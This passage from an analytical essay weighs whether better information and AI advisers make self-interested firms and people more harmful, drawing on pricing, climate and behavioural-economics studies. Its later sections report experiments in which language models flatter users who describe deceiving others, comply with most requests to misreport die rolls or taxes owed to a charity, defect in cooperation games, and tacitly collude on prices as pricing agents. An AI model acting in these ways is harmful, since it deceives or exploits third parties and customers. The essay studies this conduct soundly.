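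ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499, partly because they feared losing customers' goodwill. With that cap, consumer surplus would fall by only 2%, and profit would still be 8% higher than with the best single price. Concern for its reputation would therefore have led the company to avoid most of the harm and give up more than half of its extra profit.

A second experiment tested Dubé and Misra's predictions on new customers. ZipRecruiter earned an average of $22.57 from each small business that saw the $99 price, $37.79 from each that saw a price of $249, and $41.59 from each that saw a personalised price capped at $499. These results are close to the predictions, though the difference in earnings between the $249 price and the personalised price is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

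The claim that most customers would benefit depends on the comparison with $327, a price ZipRecruiter had never charged all its customers. Every personalised price that Dubé and Misra calculated from the first experiment was above the original $99. An earlier version of the study, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2021), estimated that personalised pricing would reduce consumer surplus by 47% compared with charging everyone $99. Dubé and Misra prefer $327 as the baseline because a maturing company would eventually have discovered that it was charging too little.

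That is reasonable for a large company with a pricing department. But a small firm that starts using AI may learn about its market and its individual customers at the same time, and its customers will then lose the benefit of the firm's ignorance of both. ZipRecruiter settled on $249 for everyone soon after the first experiment, and was still charging it in 2021. Even without personalised pricing, its customers paid two and a half times as much as before, because the company had learned about their average willingness to pay.

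The businesses that paid less under personalised pricing tended to be smaller and to offer their employees fewer benefits. Someone who gives extra weight to customers who benefit little from the service could therefore prefer personalised prices even though total surplus falls. Dubé and Misra also simulated rules barring ZipRecruiter from using some of the answers on the form. Several of these rules left customers worse off than full personalisation did, so limiting the customer data a firm can use doesn't reliably protect customers.

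### Forecasts that help both sides

Better information can also help a firm waste less. Suppose a baker sells loaves for 3 each and spends 1 to make each one. He can sell either 60 or 100 a day, with equal probability. Without a forecast, he earns the most by baking 100 every day and throwing away 40 on slow days. With an accurate forecast, he bakes the right number, his average daily profit rises from 140 to 160, and his customers get as much bread as before. If each loaf costs 2 to make, he earns the most without a forecast by baking only 60, and 40 customers get no bread on busy days. In that case, an accurate forecast helps customers too, provided he doesn't use it to raise his prices on busy days.

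In a 2007 study, the economist Robert Jensen measured a gain of this kind among fishermen in Kerala, India. Before mobile phones, crews usually landed their fish at their local beach without knowing what buyers were paying elsewhere. They threw away 5% to 8% of the catch because nobody at that beach wanted it, while buyers a few miles away ran short. Phone coverage reached different stretches of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001, and Jensen compared them. Once crews could phone buyers along the coast from their boats, the waste almost disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and the price consumers paid fell by about 4%.

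Consumers shared in this gain because many boats competed to sell to them. A single company that owned the whole fleet could have used the same information to land less fish in markets where buyers would pay higher prices.

A ride-hailing company's gain depends partly on which customer preferences it knows. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes estimates for a platform that could set each rider's price based on their sensitivity to both price and waiting time. Compared with uniform pricing, riders would complete more trips, and profit would rise by about 8% for the platform and 13% for drivers. Consumer surplus would fall by 2% to 3%, although 62.5% of riders would be better off. If the platform based prices only on riders' willingness to wait, its profit would rise by just 1%, but consumer surplus would not change.

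These figures come from a model of how riders and drivers would respond, not from a trial. They suggest that a platform can match impatient riders with quick pick-ups without making riders as a group worse off, but that it has a strong financial reason to also find out who will tolerate a higher price.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Competition limits what a firm can do with knowledge of its customers, because drivers who find one petrol station too expensive can go to another. But stations can also use software to watch each other's prices.

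Suppose two fuel stations face each other across a road. Each earns 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 a day if both charge a low price. If only one station cuts its price, it takes most of the other's customers and earns at a rate of 18 a day until the other responds. Both then charge the low price for a day before returning to the high one.

If the rival's manager takes a day to respond, the station that cuts its price gains 8 on the first day and loses 4 on the second, so cutting pays. If the rival uses software that responds within an hour, the station gains about 0.3 and then loses 4. A station that also uses software may try a few price cuts, find that they bring in hardly any extra customers, and stop making them. It can also try charging a little more for an hour, and reverse the increase if its rival doesn't follow. Prices can settle at a high level in this way without the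 owners ever having spoken to each other. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. (Researchers have also seen language models do it in simulated markets.)

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows that simple rules for reacting to a rival's price can raise prices in a competitive market, even if no software learns to punish rivals. A shop has little to gain from starting a price war if it knows that a faster rival will always undercut it automatically.

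But better information can also make collusion harder to sustain. A firm that foresees a very busy weekend has more to gain by undercutting its rivals that weekend. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker showed in a 2019 theoretical article that better predictions of demand can make collusion possible in some markets and break it up in others.

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest petrol. The rule also gives pricing software almost perfect information about competitors' prices.

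Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones do. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

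Stations that adopted the software may have differed from others in ways that also affected their profits, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. A brand's headquarters may help all its stations buy the software, whatever their local circumstances. The researchers estimated that adoption raised a station's margin (the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price) by about 15%.

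The effect depended on competition. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found no clear change in margins at stations without local competitors, and the highest prices at those stations fell. If the software had raised margins mainly by predicting what drivers would pay, margins should have risen at those stations too.

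The timing also fits tacit collusion. In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the local stations had adopted the software, which is roughly what one would expect if the software had to learn. Stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to match an increase. Where both stations in an area adopted the software, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre. A driver filling a 40-litre tank therefore paid about €1.60 more, a small harm that a firm can impose on thousands of people.

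The study's main weakness is that the researchers never saw the software. Some stations they counted as adopters may have changed their habits for another reason, and a brand that promoted the software may have changed its pricing policy at the same time. The researchers also stress that they have no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company. Still, margins rose only when every local station had adopted the software, which is hard to explain unless the software weakened competition.

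The software gave stations more information and also let them change prices faster. A manager who knew every rival's price but could change his own only once a day would have found it much harder to deter rivals from cutting theirs.

### RealPage and the law

Competition law in most countries forbids firms from agreeing on prices, but allows them to arrive at the same high price independently. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that simply adopts pricing software on its own would break the law in few places. They suggest that regulators could test the software in simulated markets, or forbid particular rules such as instantly punishing a price cut. Regulators could not do this with human managers, whose pricing rules are in their heads.

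Firms face more legal risk if they get their pricing software from the same developer as their competitors. Harrington (2024) notes that petrol stations are a natural market for outside developers, because petrol pricing is complicated and prices can change several times a day. If competitors all send their data to the same developer, it can coordinate their prices without any direct contact between them.

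American renters accused the software company RealPage of doing this for landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023 they filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. According to Mondaq's *DOJ's Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*, landlords had given RealPage private information about signed leases, discounts and empty apartments, and its software used this information to recommend rents to their competitors.

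RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, RealPage may not sell software that uses competitors' sensitive data if the data are less than a year old or concern current leases, and a court-appointed monitor supervises the company. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026. In July, Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, became the fifth company to settle with the department. In October, a court in Tennessee approved the class-action settlements, worth nearly $360 million to renters.

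There was no trial, and neither RealPage nor Willow Bridge admitted wrongdoing, so the settlements don't establish whether the software raised rents or by how much. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case. The state's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of its metropolitan areas. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, a group of states asked the court in September to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had ended their claims.

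Several states have passed laws of their own. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* separates rules on using competitors' data from rules on using customers' data, which are often called "surveillance pricing" laws. Surveillance pricing laws are changing quickly. On 19 November 2026, business groups were still pressing New York's governor to veto a ban, and the state's attorney general was arguing against them (Dan Clark, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, 2026). A week earlier, New York City's council had passed its own ban (Fox Rothschild, *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban*, 2026).

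| Place | What the rule restricts | Position in mid-to-late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, if firms conspire or someone coerces a firm into adopting the price | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Rent-setting software that uses landlords' private data | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Personalised prices at retailers and delivery services; other online sellers must generally disclose them | Starts in July 2027 |
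| Maryland | Using personal data to charge someone more for food at large grocers and delivery services | In force since October 2026 |
| New Jersey | Software that coordinates landlords' rents, and personalised grocery prices | Starts in July and August 2027 |
| New York State | Undisclosed use of personal data to set a price | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State | Most personalised pricing | Awaiting the governor's decision |
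| New York City | Most personalised pricing | Awaiting the mayor's decision |

In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy of acting "aggressively" against deceptive or unfair personalised prices, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act Prohibits Surveillance Pricing For Groceries*. National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* explains that New Jersey's rent law covers software that combines private information from two or more owners.

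The rules about private data would not have prevented what seems to have happened in Germany, because the petrol stations' prices were public. California's definition isn't limited to private data, but it still requires a conspiracy or coercion. Two stations that buy different software and let it learn on its own probably wouldn't break either kind of rule.

The rules about personalised prices have a different gap, because most of them allow discounts. The seller with three customers could advertise a price of 10 and offer "personal discounts" of 4 and 7 to the second and third, and everyone would pay what they paid before. New York City's bill is meant to prevent this by requiring sellers to offer each discount to everyone who meets published conditions.

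Disclosure is a weaker remedy. New York requires sellers to display "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A shopper who reads this learns that the seller used her data, but not whether her neighbour pays less. Connecticut's notice will be more useful, since it must state that the seller used her data to increase the price. But knowing this won't save her money if she has nowhere else to buy.

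### What ExxonMobil knew about warming

People harmed by a firm's pollution can't protect themselves by refusing to buy, as customers sometimes can. Journalists discovered in 2015 that the oil company Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause dangerous warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked how accurate the company's own forecasts had been.

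In a conference summary, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) report comparing the projections of scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, with the temperatures that followed. Most of the projections were accurate, and they were at least as skilful as those of academic and government scientists. The company's scientists correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted when human-caused warming would first become detectable. They also reasonably estimated how much carbon dioxide people could emit while keeping warming below 2°C.

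The company's public statements were very different. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses ExxonMobil of exaggerating uncertainties, criticising climate models and pretending not to know whether human-caused warming would ever be measurable.

ExxonMobil responded that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 case in which a New York judge cleared it of fraud and praised its employees' diligence. That case was about what the company had told investors about the cost of future climate rules, not whether its public claims contradicted its own science. A better point in its favour is that its scientists published some of their climate research in journals.

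ExxonMobil's conduct is strong evidence that a firm can understand a harm accurately and go on causing it, but weaker evidence that understanding made the firm more dangerous. Without the forecasts, the company would probably have sold just as much oil, and it could have opposed climate rules out of ignorance. The forecasts may have helped it see earlier how much it stood to lose from such rules, but comparing its projections with its public statements can't show whether it lobbied harder as a result.

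Accurate forecasts also gave the company little selfish reason to change. Suppose a firm supplies 3% of the world's oil, and competitors would replace two-thirds of whatever it stopped selling. If it closed down, it would lose all its profit and reduce the world's oil use by 1%. Its directors could therefore believe their scientists' reports and still decide to keep drilling.

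## Experiments on self-interested people given information or time to reason

In a laboratory, researchers can vary what people know about their effect on a stranger and how long they have to think. There is no way to run such a test on ExxonMobil's past to see whether the company would have behaved better or worse without the climate forecasts.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked subjects to choose between two options, A and B, for themselves and an anonymous stranger. Economists call this a dictator game because the stranger has no say. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, gives the payoffs. Option A paid the decider $6 and option B paid $5. In the first version, everyone could see that the stranger would get $1 from A and $5 from B, and 74% of deciders chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get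 $4 more.

In the second version, the stranger's payoffs had an even chance of being swapped, which would make A better for both people. Deciders could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among deciders who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, only 25% took the $6.

The table uses these shares to estimate roughly what the information was worth to the stranger, assuming that informed deciders always choose A when it is better for both people. It also includes a case in which nobody can get the information. A and B then both give the stranger $3 on average, so even a kind decider has no reason to give up a dollar.

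| What deciders know | Decider's average | Stranger's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| Only what they click to find out | $5.73 | $3.84 |
| Everything, without asking | $5.63 | $4.48 |

Information helps the stranger, but more than two-fifths of the benefit disappears if deciders have to ask for it.

The deciders earn less when they know more, because they use the information to be kind. A decider who cared only about money would take the $6 whatever he learned. The 26% who took it in the first version, even though they knew what it did to the stranger, come closest to self-interested principals. Pessimists worry most about information that helps people get what they want, such as files on the dockers that help a ruler break a strike. The experiment doesn't test this, because nothing behind the button could help a decider earn more.

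Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replicated it in a double-blind experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, from 55% when researchers told people the consequences to about 39% when people could choose whether to find out.

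People who ask for the information also seem to be kinder already. According to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, 36% of people who asked took the selfish option at their partner's expense, compared with 45% of those who learned the consequences without asking. An adviser that discusses effects on third parties only when asked will therefore tend to inform people who were already less likely to act selfishly.

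The same article reports that 60% of people who stayed ignorant chose selfishly, which is hard to reconcile with the 15.6-point fall. If 40% of people stay ignorant, and 40% of those people and 64% of the rest choose generously, then about 54% of all choices are generous, almost the same as when everybody knows. Either the figures come from different sets of experiments, or the fall counts only people who chose to get the information and then gave. In the second case, strangers lost less than the 15.6-point figure suggests.

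Wilful ignorance blurs the line between harming someone by mistake and harming them out of self-interest. By the definition used so far, a person who would have chosen B if he had known the consequences has hurt the stranger by mistake. But he could have avoided the mistake with one click, and making it earned him a dollar.

### Excuses and defaults

Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain this behaviour with a model of people who want money, care somewhat about others and like to think well of themselves. Someone who takes the money after learning that the stranger will suffer has to admit that he is thoroughly selfish. If he takes it without looking, he has shown only that he isn't especially generous, since plenty of people who care only a little about others do the same. Such people can therefore keep both the dollar and most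 of their self-respect by not looking.

If people avoid information because it could embarrass them, they should be more likely to avoid it before choosing than afterwards. Grossman and van der Weele let some participants look at the information before choosing and others only afterwards. Someone who only wanted to make a good decision would be more eager to look beforehand, but more people stayed ignorant when they could look first. In a second experiment, some people paid to avoid finding out.

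However, many people stay ignorant without strongly preferring to. In Grossman (2014), *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, 45% of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the consequences, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, note that inattention and poor memory may explain a sizable part of what looks like avoidance. They also list settings in which researchers found no effect, including Norwegian samples and some donation experiments. Across the 14 studies they could compare, the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%.

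Some people who don't look may also think they are doing nothing wrong. Drawing on his work with Arne Weiss, Spiekermann suggests that some subjects believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that somebody will suffer without it. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) list this as one of three possible mechanisms, alongside fear of looking bad and fear of guilt, and complain that researchers have seldom distinguished them. An honest AI adviser could tell a person with a lenient view of fairness that other people don't share it, but this won't help someone looking for an excuse.

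An experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, which Spiekermann also describes, shows how wrong such views can be. One player could split $10 equally, keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between the two. The coin toss favours the proposer, who gets $6.50 on average. Among proposers, 81% thought the toss fair, and on average they guessed that 76% of recipients would agree, but only 51% did. A proposer with accurate information about recipients' views would at least have known that about half of them didn't think the toss fair.

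The default results suggest that AI could do some good by mentioning other people without being asked. If an assistant drafting a plan for the factory owner adds a line about the people downstream, he has to make an effort to ignore them. Vu warns that moralising can backfire because it threatens people's self-image and gives them more reason to avoid the information, though this needs more testing. Unlike Grossman's subjects, the factory owner can also switch to an assistant that doesn't mention the people downstream.

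The subjects in these experiments are mostly students or people recruited online, and they play for a few dollars. The British Psychological Society notes that the studies pooled by Vu and colleagues came mainly from Germany and the United States, with a few from Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Such experiments can show that ordinary people avoid awkward facts even when they gain very little by it. We can't infer from them how often rulers or companies do the same, because their incentives could make avoidance either more or less common.

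A student loses nothing by staying ignorant, but a ruler who avoids news of a famine loses the tax on the next harvest, so he has a selfish reason to find out. But he can also get other people to keep the facts from him. Grossman and van der Weele give the example of executives at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. The executives argued at trial that they hadn't known about any fraud, although they had told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounts. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he didn't ask about the extermination camps because he didn't want to know what was happening there. Speer had an obvious motive for saying so, since ignorance was his defence, but powerful people wouldn't use this defence if nobody ever believed it.

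### Time to think

If people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection, an AI that helps them reason could make them more selfish. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, reported evidence from ten studies that people are like this. In one kind of game they used, four strangers each decide how much money to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. If each starts with 10 and the pot doubles, everyone ends up with 20 when all of them contribute everything. But a player gets back only half of each unit he contributes, so he always earns more by contributing nothing. People who decided quickly contributed more than people who took their time.

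*Registered Replication Report* (2017) repeated the most important test in 21 laboratories, making some subjects decide quickly and others wait before deciding. The hurried group had contributed 8.6 percentage points more than the other group in the original data, but it contributed 0.37 points less in the replications, which is effectively no difference.

The replication also shows how the original result could have come about. About two-thirds of the hurried subjects missed the deadline, while fewer than one in ten of those told to wait answered too early. Dropping everyone who broke the rules, as the original analysis did, produces a gap of about 10 points, but it compares the fastest third of the hurried group with nearly all of the other group. If fast people happen to be more generous, the hurried group will look more generous even if hurrying had no effect.

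*Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 22 studies with more than 12,000 subjects and found that promoting intuition over deliberation had an effect very close to zero. Time pressure, mental distraction and tiredness do little or nothing. Asking people to follow their emotions and not their reason does seem to increase contributions, by about 15 points, but this may be because subjects can guess from the instruction what the experimenter would like to see.

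There is no good evidence that thinking makes people either greedy or kind. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because having a few more seconds to think is a poor substitute for having a capable adviser. The game is also too simple to reward much thought. Once a player sees that he keeps more by giving nothing, he has nothing else to work out, because he will never meet the other three players again.

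### When the other side can hit back

Reasoning has more to do when people meet repeatedly. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted subjects by their scores on an intelligence test, and had them play within groups of similar ability. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the player's own first:

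| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **Player cheats** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, cheating earns more in a single round. But after each round, chance determined whether the same pair would play again. Suppose the chance of another round is always three in four, so a pair can expect to play four rounds. Two players who always cooperate get 48 each per round, for an expected total of 192. If one cheats in the first round and the partner responds by cheating from then on, the first cheat gets 50 once, a gain of 2, and then 25 in each later round, an expected loss of 69. His expected total is 125.

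In an earlier version of the paper, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), groups with higher and lower scores started with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose until it was almost universal in the higher-scoring groups, while it declined in the lower-scoring groups.

The more intelligent players don't seem to have been nicer, since nicer players would probably have cooperated more from the start. Proto and colleagues found the strongest effect of intelligence where they had expected it, when a player is tempted by a small gain now that leads to a larger loss later. They reasoned that a player may settle on a sensible strategy and then lose sight of it in the moment. They also grouped people by personality. Agreeableness, which includes altruism and trust, raised cooperation too, but only for a while, whereas the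 effect of intelligence lasted. These results are the best laboratory evidence for the hope that better reasoning will make selfish people behave better.

This is still not quite a test of uplift, because Proto and colleagues sorted people who already differed in intelligence rather than making anyone more intelligent. People who score well on intelligence tests may also differ in schooling or in how much they trust others. There are signs that they differ in more than foresight. In a trust game that Proto and colleagues cite, one player sends money to a second, who can return some of it and faces no consequences if he doesn't. More intelligent second players returned more when the first player had been generous, and less when he had been mean. Foresight alone would have led them to keep everything. A selfish ruler who borrows his reasoning from an AI would gain the foresight but not the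 habit of returning favours.

The result also depends on the partner's power to retaliate. If the partner can't retaliate and keeps cooperating, a cheat earns 50 every round, for a total of 200, compared with 192 from honest play. With the payoffs above, cheating is worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below about 11%. A player who sees this will cooperate only with partners who can retaliate, and exploit the rest. The students were evenly matched, since each could cost the other 23 a round. Two large firms that deal with each other every month are in much the same position. Dockers have less power to retaliate against a ruler, especially once he knows who would lead a strike.

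Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, come closer to that case because they mixed players of different abilities and told them about those abilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation because the more intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. They also used a game in which both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome, so the fair solution is to take turns. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred, and coordination broke down.

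As with Kant's devils, the effect of better reasoning seems to depend on who else gets it. A government with AI facing citizens without it is more like these mixed pairs than like a pair of clever players. But the students differed only in test scores, and an AI adviser that could predict what a weaker partner would do might remove some of the suspicion.

### Advice from AI

Few experiments have used AI as the source of the information or reasoning, and the most relevant ones have tested encouragement more than facts. In one, published in 2024 by Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues, people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could lie undetected. Before reporting, some read advice written by a language model or by a person. Encouragement to lie increased lying, but encouragement to be honest didn't reduce it. The model's advice had about the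 same effect as the human advice, and knowing the source didn't change that effect.

Everybody already knew that a higher number paid more, so the advice taught them nothing about the die or the money. That means this isn't epistemic uplift. The advice probably gave participants permission to lie, much as the unclicked button did for Dana and colleagues' subjects, though participants still had to tell the lie themselves, unlike people who delegate a dishonest task to a machine. The lopsided result is a bad sign for the hope that AI will persuade selfish people to behave better, but the model was primitive by today's standards and the advice was only a short text.

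In 2025 Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues tested flattery in more realistic conversations. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

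The AI made its users *less* well informed about their own conduct, which left the people they had quarrelled with worse off. This supports the optimists' claim that error does harm, but not the hope that people will choose to correct their errors, because the users preferred the model that kept them mistaken.

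## Tests of AI assistants that act for a self-interested user

People who only take advice from AI still have to do the selfish thing themselves or find another person willing to do it. People who hand the whole task to an assistant need to do neither, so the assistant could make its user more dangerous without teaching him anything. It could also make him less dangerous by refusing to do something he would otherwise have done himself or paid someone else to do.

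### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. Subjects watched ten rolls on a screen and earned a cent for each point, so a truthful report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some subjects reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to tell a simple program how to report for them.

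| How the subject reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated more when their instructions could be vaguer. Köbis and colleagues think this is because a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out, much as subjects in the dictator games kept an extra dollar by not clicking a button. But the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Some subjects may also have just picked a setting near the middle. In a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate, about half did so whichever kind of program they had, so they don't seem to have been looking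 for an excuse to cheat.

About a quarter of the subjects who wrote instructions in ordinary English asked for some cheating, and in the die-roll task they asked human agents for it about as often as they asked language models. Across this task and a second one, human agents obeyed between 25% and 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

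In the second task, subjects earned money and then declared it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so lying took money from the charity. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. If 100 people each tried to hide $10 this way, the charity would lose $105 if 30 human agents complied and $210 if 60 models did.

Köbis and colleagues restrained the models most reliably by adding a flat prohibition on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. Gentler reminders about honesty worked on GPT-4 but mostly failed on the three newer models in the die-roll task. A user who wants to cheat won't add the prohibition, so his employer or the developer would have to. All four models came out in 2023 or 2024, so the results don't show how often current models would follow such a prohibition.

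The users of these models gained an agent that was less likely to refuse, not better information or reasoning. For a ruler, such an agent could matter as much as better information, because a program that draws up an arrest list won't warn the people on it the night before, as a human official might.

Other people's disapproval may not discourage users from delegating decisions to AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment in which people behaved about as generously when a partner had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over by chance.

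### Whether reasoning makes assistants less cooperative

A model that obeys its user may still have to decide how to treat other people when the user's instructions don't cover this. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with the common-pot game that Rand and colleagues used, in which each player could contribute 100 points or keep them. They compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and ran 100 trials of each.

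| Developer | Contributed, ordinary model | Contributed, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% | 93% |

The title of Li and Shirado's paper refers to the finding by Rand and colleagues that people give less after thinking, which 21 laboratories failed to replicate. Among models, the difference in giving is far too large to be chance, at least for the first three developers. GPT-4o also contributed less when Li and Shirado made it reason in steps, and with 15 steps it contributed only a third of the time. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure its own self-interest, which may have decided the answer.

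A selfish user playing a single game would want his assistant to keep the points, and the reasoning models served that narrow interest better. They did much worse over ten rounds, where groups of four o1 models averaged 740 points and groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of their contributions, but the more copies of o1 a group had, the less the whole group earned.

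Proto and colleagues found the opposite among students. More intelligent groups cooperated more when they met repeatedly. The results may differ partly because Li and Shirado didn't tell the models how many rounds to expect. They said only that future interactions were uncertain, so a model had little reason to build goodwill with its partners.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports tests of nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cheats can't be punished in a later round. All eight modern models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 mini, cheated essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the only older model, did not. When told how similar the other player was to them, six of the nine moved gradually from always cheating to always cooperating as the similarity rose. This makes sense even for a selfish player, who can't expect an exact copy of himself to cooperate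 while he cheats.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate in repeated games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). The identity of a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. The ranking is rough because the most advanced models had only one trial of each combination and played only against fixed programs, while smaller models also played one another.

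The last round of a ten-round game is more revealing, because neither player can retaliate afterward. In Affonso's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 5 points instead of 3. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. A purely selfish user would be better off with Gemini 3 Pro as his agent, but the people he deals with would be better off if he used Claude.

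In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 adjusted mainly to how the other player behaved. They cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was always in their own interest. Together, these studies suggest that reasoning doesn't by itself make an assistant greedy in repeated dealings. Most assistants will take a free gain from a stranger, and how they treat a regular partner depends heavily on how their developer trained them.

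### Agents that set prices

When competing firms cooperate on prices, their customers pay more. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices for two rival firms over 300 rounds. The agents' instructions were to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, but they soon settled on prices above the competitive level, which is the level where neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.

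To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more, so fear of retaliation was at least part of the cause. They repeated the main test on GPT-5.2 in February 2026. It charged an average of 1.79 for a product that cost 1 to make, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

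This kind of collusion breaks down under many conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents running on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price when both aimed at long-run profit. The excess fell to 10% when one of them aimed only at immediate profit. With three sellers it was 36%, but with five it was only 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one.

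One comparison comes close to directly testing epistemic uplift. When one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, customers overpaid by only 7%. Giving that agent the information its competitor already had would therefore roughly triple the overpayment.

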